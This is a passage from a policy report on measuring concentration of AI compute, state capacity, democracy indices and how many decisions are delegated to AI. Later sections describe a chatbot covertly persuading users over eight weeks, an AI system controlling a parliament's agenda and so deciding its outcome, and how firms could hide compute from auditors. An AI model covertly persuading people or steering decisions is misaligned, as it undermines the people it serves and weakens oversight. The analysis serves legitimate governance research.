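Estimating chip use requires different evidence, because a developer that rents its chips doesn't appear among the buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method for each company. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It divides the added power among chip types according to that mix, then calculates the number of each type from the power each chip draws. The result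 is about 1.74 million H100e, or one for every 1,100 watts.

Spending provides a check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which at plausible rental prices gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the power-based figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000.

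The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, might explain the difference. Epoch relies mainly on the memo but allows for a larger error, because the memo is one company's estimate of a rival's capacity.

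Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use their parent companies' chips. The parents disclose little about how they split these chips between frontier AI, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
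| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch treats the compute for this differently for each developer. It includes this compute in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it, but tries to exclude it from OpenAI's, because OpenAI didn't pay for it. Whether this compute is included could change a developer's estimate by 10–25%.

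### From shares to an index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) summarises how concentrated a set of holdings is. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If n holders have equal shares, each has 100/n per cent, and the HHI is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives n. When shares are unequal, the same division gives the effective number of holders, which is the number of equal holders that would produce the same HHI.

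The index depends heavily on which total is used to calculate the shares. The table below shows the index for the five developers, based first on their shares of the 6.127 million H100e they use between them and then on their shares of the compute in operation worldwide. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of these were running by then.

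| Developer | Share of the five's total | Squared | Share of 16 million | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| All five | 100% | About 2,220 | 38.3% | About 325 |

An HHI of 2,220 corresponds to an effective number of about 4.5, so the five developers share their compute fairly evenly. These developers contribute 325 points to the world's HHI. Using the world's total compute as the denominator multiplies each developer's share by 0.383 and each squared share by 0.383², or about 0.15.

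The 325 points are only part of the world's HHI, which also includes the squared shares of the users of the other 62%. If those users were all tiny, the index would stay near 325, with an effective number of about 31. If a single user had all the rest, the index would be about 4,130 and the effective number 2.4. Assuming that nobody else uses more than OpenAI gives a more plausible upper limit of about 970, or an effective number of at least 10. But that assumption might fail if an analyst counted Google as one user, combining DeepMind with the company's advertising systems.

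Uncertainty about the five developers' use affects their contribution to the world index proportionally much more than it affects the HHI among them. If each developer's use can take any value in its 90% range, the HHI among the five lies between about 2,060 and 2,810, and the effective number between 3.6 and 4.9. Their contribution to the world index lies between about 155 and 680 points. An error that inflates all five estimates by the same percentage leaves their shares of the group's total unchanged but raises their shares of the world total. The world total is also uncertain. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running, and the five median estimates contribute about 580 points.

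Compute is more concentrated by owner than by user. Google's 25% share adds 625 points, and the other four hyperscalers' combined 46% adds at least 529, the figure if they split it equally. These five owners alone total about 1,150 points, which exceeds the maximum of 970 for users.

Use of computing power may become more concentrated. In a simple illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If they split that share equally, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 points to 800 and then 3,200. But Epoch notes that the build-out can't keep accelerating without dramatic economic change, since spending on chips and data centres was already heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026.

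### Further up the supply chain

All these chips depend on a few manufacturers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the main components of the leading American designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the logic wafers, which do the calculations, and packages them with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90% and lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. A 90% share alone adds 8,100 points to the HHI, so the effective number of advanced chipmakers is at most 1.2. The HHI for the machines is 10,000.

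Epoch's data also show that four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in late 2025, but only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The designers can outbid phone makers if logic wafers are scarce, but if memory is scarce they must wait for new factories, because there are hardly any other buyers to outbid. The main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025, so an indicator that tracked only packaging would have shown supply easing just as memory tightened.

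The difference between a supplier's control of future chips and an owner's control of installed ones matters less when the total stock grows quickly. Epoch estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by December. An owner that kept all its chips but received no new ones that year would have lost about two-thirds of its share of the world total.

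Governments can use a country's dependence on foreign memory to limit its computing power. US export controls on high-bandwidth memory effectively closed the Chinese market, to which Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million units in December 2024 alone, before the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute will be under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% in 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. It also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

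### Where firms are based and where machines stand

Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, distinguishes where companies are based from where their work is done. It divides the supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity, and records which elements each country's firms supply and which are produced or operated on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of them is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced or operated in Vietnam.

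Liu and Turobov stress that hosting a company's head office or its factories doesn't by itself give a government control. Switzerland can regulate its companies' head offices but can't inspect their factories abroad, while Vietnam can inspect a foreign company's plant but can't give orders to its head office. The counts also show dependence rather than power because they treat every element as equal, so supplying helium adds as much to a country's count as designing chips.

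The share of AI compute that American companies own is easily confused with the share located in the United States. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, counting their hardware in any country. Using customs records, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, whoever owns it. The two figures are close by coincidence. If an American company built its next data centre in Norway, the share located in the United States would fall, but the share owned by American companies would not.

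China's share also depends on the definition. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute and, using customs data, that about 10% is located in China. The ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Including them would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8.5% at the median, and to about 7% or 13% at the ends of the range. Data that count only verified sites are likely to miss more. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data to compare countries' AI computing clusters and advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

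Individual sites can provide an independent check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove. From that they estimated how much power its computers could draw and how many Huawei chips that power could run. They excluded a zone that had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were operating. They estimate the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch's table of record-breaking sites, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was about the size that Horinger reached in August 2026.

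Horinger is small by comparison, but Chinese companies and authorities have most of the control over it. Huawei designed and owns the chips, and the site is on Chinese territory under Chinese law. A customer renting from an American cloud provider in a third country may use far more compute, but two foreign governments might be able to cut off that customer's access.

Most countries have neither large owners nor large sites. Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford professor, told TIME that AI chips were highly concentrated in only 30 countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call places with no such chips for hire "compute deserts". A world HHI can fall without any chips becoming available in these places, so countries without their own compute need a separate indicator of whether their residents can rent it, and from how many jurisdictions.

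### How far compute translates into capability

A large share of the world's compute may give its holder less of an advantage if better methods can replace chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

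A large fleet of chips can perform 10²⁶ operations quickly. An H100's peak speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at peak speed Anthropic's December 2025 fleet could do it in about 12 hours and Horinger could do it in about a week. Training runs achieve only part of peak speed, but at a third of it Horinger would still need only about three weeks. A lack of chips therefore can't fully explain why Chinese developers trail the frontier.

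Chinese developers are also finding ways to use less compute. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot had redesigned the part of a model that relates words to one another so that it needs less computation and memory.

But researchers need compute to find better methods, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers can't find out which ideas work without running experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that formula, a developer with the same labour and a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast (0.1^0.45). The exponents are an assumption, but with any positive exponent on compute, the developer with less compute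 would progress more slowly.

Compute matters even more directly when people use a finished model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how much compute an economy has. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many of these workers.

For training, having enough compute may matter more than having the most. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could reach a "critical mass" without parity, though a single frontier training run might need millions of chips by 2030 if past trends continue. An HHI can't show whether anyone has passed such a threshold. If every holder's compute grew tenfold, the index wouldn't change, even though several more developers might be able to train a frontier model. Analysts should therefore also publish how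 many organisations hold more than a few set amounts, such as 100,000 and 1 million H100e, and revise those amounts as training needs change.

H100-equivalents measure some kinds of work poorly because they count only peak arithmetic. Running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two owners with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to run very different numbers of agents if one has newer chips.

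### Whether concentration makes oversight easier

Regulators can inspect or slow AI development more easily when they have to deal with only a few companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every task its chips perform and how many chip-hours it takes. Auditors would then check what share of those chip-hours goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it is 20%, and more than half of the compute goes to serving customers. Such a scheme is much easier to run while the largest developers use over a third of the world's compute.

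Auditors also need companies to give them access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and announces a plan to embed outside evaluators with access to its internal systems and data. This evidence is useful, but a company can withdraw voluntary access, and a customer or government that depends on the company's compute may be reluctant to insist on it.

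The audits have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, OpenAI could have hidden about 105,000 H100e at the end of 2025, more than Huawei has at Horinger. As companies grow, they could hide more compute within the same percentage.

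A few large owners are also better placed to resist a regulator or to help a government do things its citizens would reject. Most people live outside the countries that could inspect these companies, so greater concentration may make oversight easier for the US government without giving their own governments any say.

A high Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, shows only that a regulator would have few companies to inspect. A separate indicator is needed to measure whether anyone inspects them, such as the share of the world's compute whose use independent auditors can verify, broken down by the government the auditors answer to.

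## Using indices of state capacity and democracy

An audit of a company's computers does little for citizens if their government ignores the findings, or acts on them in ways that citizens oppose and can't change. To change course on AI, a society needs institutions that can reach a collective decision and institutions that can carry it out. Indices of democracy roughly track the first ability, and indices of state capacity the second. Both cover years long before the first popular chatbots, so they provide the early baseline that newer indicators lack.

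### Deciding and carrying out

The Niskanen Center's *Good Data on Good Government* divides state capacity into raising taxes, maintaining order and providing public goods, all of which a government can do without asking people what they want.

China has a strong state and very little democracy. Its leaders could probably shut down a whole class of AI systems within weeks, but citizens who wanted that couldn't elect leaders to do it. Solomon Islands is closer to the opposite case. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes regular elections and peaceful transfers of power there, yet in November 2021 the government had to ask Australia for police to help stop riots in the capital. Voters there could choose leaders who wanted to restrict AI, but those leaders would have few means of enforcing the restriction.

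The published indices don't separate the two abilities this cleanly. The main democracy index in that report includes a rating for "rigorous and impartial public administration", which many people would call state capacity. This rating improved in 12 of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic. Anyone comparing a democracy score with a capacity score should first check for shared items, because these alone will make the two scores move together.

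### From expert ratings to a V-Dem score

*Democracy Report 2026* comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 experts rate specific features of political systems, such as harassment of journalists or the independence of the high court. They rate most features on a five-point scale with a written definition for each point.

V-Dem combines the items in stages. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* how it calculates the Electoral Democracy Index from five components: freedom of association, freedom of expression, clean elections, the share of citizens with the right to vote, and whether citizens elect their officials. V-Dem adds the components together in one index, multiplies them in another and averages the two results. If the components have equal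 weights, and four score 1 while the fifth scores 0.5, the additive result is 0.9 and the product is 0.5. The final score is therefore 0.7, which reflects the low component more than a plain average of the five would. The Liberal Democracy Index, which V-Dem uses for most of its headline findings, adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

Experts have different standards, so V-Dem combines their answers with a statistical model rather than a simple average. The model assumes that each country has a true but unobserved level on each item, and that each expert has personal thresholds for giving a 2, a 3 and so on. Suppose the true level runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives a 3 to anything above 60, while the stricter expert B requires 75. A country at 70 gets a 3 from A and a 2 from B. The model has estimated both thresholds from the experts' other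 ratings, so it treats the answers as consistent and places the country between 60 and 75. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings often move in the opposite direction from everyone else's, and reports wider ranges where experts disagree.

V-Dem typically has five to ten raters for each observation, and they often disagree, with a standard deviation that is usually 20–25% of the scale. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, which can change the scores for past years. A time series should therefore come from a single version of the data, not from successive annual reports.

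### Two measures of how well governments work

The World Bank builds its Worldwide Governance Indicators from other organisations' ratings. The economists Kaufmann and Kraay, who have described the method, list 35 sources that record the perceptions of experts and survey respondents. The World Bank combines these into six scores: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption. Government effectiveness is the closest to state capacity, and voice and accountability is the closest to democracy, so averaging all six would make the two harder to tell apart.

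Each score has a margin of error, which matters most in comparisons. If two countries score 60 and 65, each with a standard error of 3, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The 90% margin is then about 7 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap, so the data can't show which government works better.

The World Bank changed its method in 2025 to let the global average vary over time. Under the earlier approach, a score mainly showed a country's position relative to the rest. If AI had weakened every government equally, no score would have moved, which would have been a serious flaw in an indicator of retained choice. The World Bank (2025) also warns that the indicators are often too coarse to guide specific reforms. If an AI regulator lost half its engineers, its country's score for government effectiveness probably wouldn't change.

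Hanson and Sigman measure state capacity more directly in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021). They identify three dimensions: extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order) and administrative capacity (running services). They assume that one unobserved quantity explains much of the variation in their indicators, and estimate it from how the indicators vary together. The documentation of *The State Capacity Dataset* lists 21 indicators in the final model. According to Our World in Data's *State capacity index* (2025), the estimates cover 177 countries and are meant to be distinct from regime type and economic development.

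The *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* is of limited use for studying an AI transition because it stops in 2015. The copy that the University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government Institute (QoG) downloaded in November 2025 still ended there. Researchers can use the index as a baseline, but not to check, for example, what happened to American state capacity in 2025, when more than 300,000 federal employees left the government, according to an estimate that Nord and colleagues cite.

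Even an updated series could be misleading. A tax office that rents an AI system from a foreign company may collect more revenue, and so appear to have more extractive capacity, while losing the staff who could collect taxes without the system. Losing them would make it harder for the office to reverse course.

### What the 2026 reports found

V-Dem's headline result depends heavily on how it weights countries.

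| Each country counts according to | Peak of the world average | Decline from the peak by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| Size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The unweighted decline has been statistically significant since 2020. Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted figure because they want to describe the average person's experience. For AI, the last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because most of the companies and machines that everyone else depends on are in a few rich countries.

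V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Thirteen of the 87 are close enough to the dividing line that they might be autocracies, and 8 of the 92 might be democracies. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, though either extreme would require all the borderline countries on one side to be misclassified and none on the other. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

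The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The drop in 2025 was the country's largest in a single year in data going back to 1789, and moved it from 20th to 51st in the world. Ratings of the legislature's checks on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 that year, while ratings of the courts' checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The election ratings hardly changed, partly because V-Dem's experts rate elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 score reuses ratings of the 2024 election. A later section covers this and other delays.

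For Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), outside analysts award 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *The report Freedom in the World 2026*, 2026). Advisers and staff then review the scores until they reach a consensus (Global Democracy Coalition, *Freedom in the World Report 2026*, 2026). The consensus score does not show how much the analysts disagreed.

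Freedom House found that freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35 in 2025, the twentieth consecutive year of global decline. Guinea-Bissau lost 8 points on the 100-point scale, while Syria and Sri Lanka each gained 5. More than half of the scores didn't change. The United States has lost 12 points over two decades, under governments of both parties, a much more gradual fall than the one V-Dem recorded.

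The two organisations also disagree about how many democracies there are. Democracy Without Borders reports that Freedom House counts 106 electoral democracies among 195 countries, unchanged from the previous year. V-Dem's upper limit is 95. V-Dem classifies 179 countries, so part of the gap may come from small states it omits, and the rest reflects its stricter definition. A set of indicators should use one of the two consistently, because switching between them could create a change larger than any that either has measured in a single year.

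### Whether the experts have become more pessimistic

V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert, but not for a shift that all the experts share. Suppose both raters in the earlier example raised their thresholds for a 3 by 15 points, to 75 and 90. The country is still at 70, but both now give it a 2. If the model still uses the old thresholds, its estimate for the country will fall below 60.

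Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that something like this may explain part of the reported global decline. Their model of the problem comes down to a simple sum:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

News coverage of threats to democracy has grown, and experts may now judge the same behaviour more harshly. Little and Meng therefore looked for measures that don't depend much on judgement.

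| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the ruling party loses elections | Roughly flat since the late 1990s |
| Winners' shares of votes and seats | Falling, so winners dominate less |
| Legal competition between parties | Rose in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
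| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

They mainly argue that leaders undermine democracy to stay in power, so if more leaders were succeeding, fewer should be losing elections. They accept that democracy could be eroding in ways that only judgement can detect, but think the evidence for a large global decline is too weak. Most of their data end between 2018 and 2021, so the study provides no evidence about the American figures for 2025.

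Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that these measures are very easy to satisfy. Most countries already have the top score on several of them, so a government can do a lot of damage before it loses a point. Among the more democratic countries, V-Dem's electoral index correlates at only 0.16 with an index that Little and Meng built from their measures. Factual measures also require judgement. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng use, two coders agreed on an item 83% of the time on average. The same fact can also have opposite meanings. Ecuador's president abolished term limits to stay in office, while Turkey's president adopted them as part of centralising power. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, also attributes the disagreement mainly to the narrower range of indicators.

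The V-Dem researchers also tested for this bias. If experts had become more pessimistic in general, most countries' scores should have fallen, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved and over 100 showed no clear change. This is good evidence against a uniform bias, though not against one that mainly affects countries with a lot of bad press. The researchers also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any, and those who did weren't consistently more negative. But this test misses experts who grew stricter and left their old ratings alone, which would create a false decline.

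In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) used an experiment to test whether pessimism about global democracy lowers experts' ratings of their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade, and asked a random half about global democracy before asking about the expert's own country. This half rated their countries' trends 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% range from 0.11 lower to 0.02 higher, so the effect may be zero. As a comparison, the researchers also asked about local restaurants. Experts who had first thought about global democracy rated the trend in restaurant quality 0.08 lower, a statistically significant effect.

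The authors take this as a sign that experts can keep pessimism about the world out of their judgments on their own subject. But the range for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants, so the experiment can't rule out a modest bias. Both halves had also already taken in years of alarming news, and a single survey question adds very little to that.

Surveys of American political scientists are consistent with V-Dem's tests but don't settle the matter. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of the proposed bias in 19 rounds of surveys by the monitoring project Bright Line Watch. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Bright Line Watch, found that experts who had answered only one or two rounds were the most pessimistic and the least accurate. An index that recruits many new raters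 in a tense year could therefore fall just because new raters are more pessimistic.

V-Dem's large country-level changes look real, but a bias shared by its expert raters could produce a drop of a few hundredths in a world average. The factual measures are also useful because election turnover shows whether voters can still remove a government, which is a form of reversal. Many of the expert ratings instead concern what restrains the government between elections. In the United States, for example, the ruling party lost the presidency in 2024, a healthy result by Little and Meng's measure, but V-Dem's rating of the legislature's checks on the new government then fell sharply.

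The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) adds event data as a third kind of evidence. Event data can show how erosion and resistance happen in practice, but they are hard to compare across countries. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, uses observable facts to predict expert scores. A growing gap between the predicted scores and the experts' actual scores would show where to look for either bias or subtle damage.

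AI could make shared bias worse. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García had two language models answer 53 of V-Dem's questions for 171 countries, for under €150. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, while Llama-3.1 rated 97% of them higher. The gaps were largest for countries that human experts also found hard to rate. Both models are now old, but newer ones may also be biased in one direction or the other. If many V-Dem experts began consulting the same assistant, they would share its errors, and V-Dem's statistical model would wrongly treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

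### Free votes on a narrowed menu

Even unbiased experts would miss some losses of retained choice, because they rate whether elections, courts and legislatures work properly. AI can reduce the options these institutions can choose from even when the institutions work properly.

Suppose three equal blocs in a parliament must choose a public, private or cooperative operator for a new national AI service. The first bloc prefers them in that order. The second prefers private, then cooperative, then public. The third prefers cooperative, then public, then private. In head-to-head votes, public beats private, private beats cooperative, and cooperative beats public, each by two blocs to one. If the parliament first votes on public against private and then puts the winner against cooperative, cooperative wins. If it starts with private against cooperative, public wins. Whoever sets the order of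 votes decides the result, even though every member votes freely.

If a parliament's staff let an AI system draw up the agenda, the system would have power over what members decide. It would have even more if it also reduced a hundred possible policies to three before any member saw them. V-Dem's ratings of clean elections, judicial independence and legislative checks could all stay the same. Some of its ratings might even improve, because one item measures whether politicians give reasoned justifications for their policies, and AI is very good at writing those.

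Researchers could check for this kind of narrowing directly. They could ask officials to list options before consulting an AI system, then record how many of those options reach the final vote and how often the vote goes against the system's recommendation.

### Chatbots and public opinion

Voters' opinions can also change without affecting the ratings. V-Dem's scale for media bias, for example, covers print and broadcast media, so a chatbot that favoured one side would fall outside it.

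*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive.

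The small covert effect is reassuring but could still decide a close vote. Suppose 40% of voters use one chatbot and its operator pushes them all towards the same side. If opinions translate directly into votes, a 1-point shift among users moves 0.4% of the electorate and changes the margin by 0.8 points. That would reverse a referendum that would otherwise end 50.3% to 49.7%. In the experiment, the chatbot instead argued against whatever each person already thought, so its effects on people with opposite views would have partly cancelled out.

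Open persuasion has a much larger effect, but people can recognise it, refuse it or listen to a chatbot from the other side. An indicator should therefore record how many people discuss politics with AI, how many companies make the chatbots they use and whether outsiders regularly test those chatbots for slant. If nearly everyone used the same chatbot, even a small bias would deserve attention.

### What an AI-specific measure of capacity would contain

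A government can score high on effectiveness and still be unable to examine an AI model. A more specific measure would cover technical staff, the power to audit companies, access to their models and the power to halt a system. For each, an analyst should distinguish what the law allows, what companies have promised and what the government has done.

| | Power on paper | Voluntary promise | Power exercised |
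|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Posts in the budget | Experts whom companies offer to lend | Model evaluations that public employees completed without company help |
| Audits | A legal right to inspect records and machines | A company's agreement to hire an auditor | Audits completed, and how many changed what the company did |
| Access to models | A legal right to test models before release | Access that a company grants and can withdraw | Share of new models tested, including internal ones, and how long before release |
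| Halting a system | A law naming who can order a stop | A company's pledge to stop | Time from order to shutdown, in a drill or a real case |

The first two columns are much easier to fill in than the third, which comparisons of AI governance such as the *Global Index on Responsible AI* omit. Figures for powers exercised are also ambiguous, since a government may have halted no systems either because it can't or because none needed halting. Drills help distinguish these cases. For example, an agency could receive an unfamiliar model without warning and report how long its staff take to evaluate it.

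The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows why the columns matter. Companies signed this set of commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

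These are voluntary promises with deadlines. If all six companies meet the first deadline, an analyst can record six promises kept, but the government will have gained no legal power to inspect anyone. The companies will also have chosen their auditors a month before the standards are due. The list includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but omits Amazon and Moonshot, the other two developers that were within six months of the frontier on 3 December.

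The promises may still be useful. They could create a profession of AI auditors who could work under a later law, and a company that broke a public promise to a president would risk provoking such a law. Audits should be scored as exercised only after an auditor has finished an inspection, the government has seen the results, and a company has had to change something it would rather have kept. US export controls on chips already belong in the last column because officials use them against unwilling companies, even though some chips are still smuggled.

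### When a capable state closes off choices

More state capacity doesn't always mean more retained choice. A government that can inspect every model and halt any system could also use those powers to watch its opponents or cut off their AI tools. Coercion is one of the three dimensions in Hanson and Sigman's estimates, so a state can raise its score by getting better at controlling its own people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI increases the danger because a government that needs fewer soldiers and officials has less reason to care what they think.

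A weak state is also risky, because companies or foreign governments may make decisions in its place. But a rise in state capacity should count as a gain for citizens only if somebody can stop their government from misusing it. V-Dem's ratings of legislative and judicial checks are better for judging that than its overall index, which can stay high because of an election held years ago.

State capacity and democracy can each change in several ways at once, as they did in the United States in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that the president signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. The executive was acting quickly and with much weaker checks, while losing many of the employees who carry out its decisions. An average of capacity and democracy would have fallen without showing which ability had declined or that the president had gained freedom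 to act.

Democratic checks don't protect every future choice either. A freely elected government with excellent staff can sign a thirty-year contract for AI services, and the next government will inherit it. Neither kind of index would fall at the signing. A more direct indicator is the share of government AI contracts, by value, that a new government could end within a year while keeping its data and paying a penalty it could afford.

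## Measuring how many decisions are handed to AI

A government that can cancel its AI contracts may still leave most of its everyday decisions to AI. Measuring this requires the share of delegated decisions, meaning those whose content AI determines, but nobody publishes that share for a whole economy. The available data cover one company's AI products, financial firms in the United Kingdom and content moderation in the European Union, and they measure different things.

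### What counts as one decision

A decision is a choice between two or more available options that changes what happens. Most decisions in an organisation, such as whether to approve a bank loan, have five stages, and different people or machines can handle each one.

| Stage | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The board decides how many bad loans it will accept |
| Proposing options | Someone lists a full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal |
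| Choosing | Someone picks the smaller loan |
| Approving | A loan officer signs |
| Executing | Software pays out the money |

The choice among options usually determines what is decided, but an earlier stage can determine it first. If an AI system shows a loan officer only one option, the system has in effect chosen. A careful record therefore shows whether a person, an AI system or both did the work at each stage.

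A person can also carry out a decision that AI has made. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations in which AI assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. A log of who sent the message would record only the human's action.

The result also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose the bank's board writes a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and software applies it to 10,000 applicants. The software has settled 10,000 cases under one decision by the board. An analyst should publish both the share of cases that software settles and the share of rules that people wrote and can still change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter the objectives and the rules. A refusal under a rule that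 the board can rewrite is a smaller loss of choice than a model's refusal that nobody at the bank can explain.

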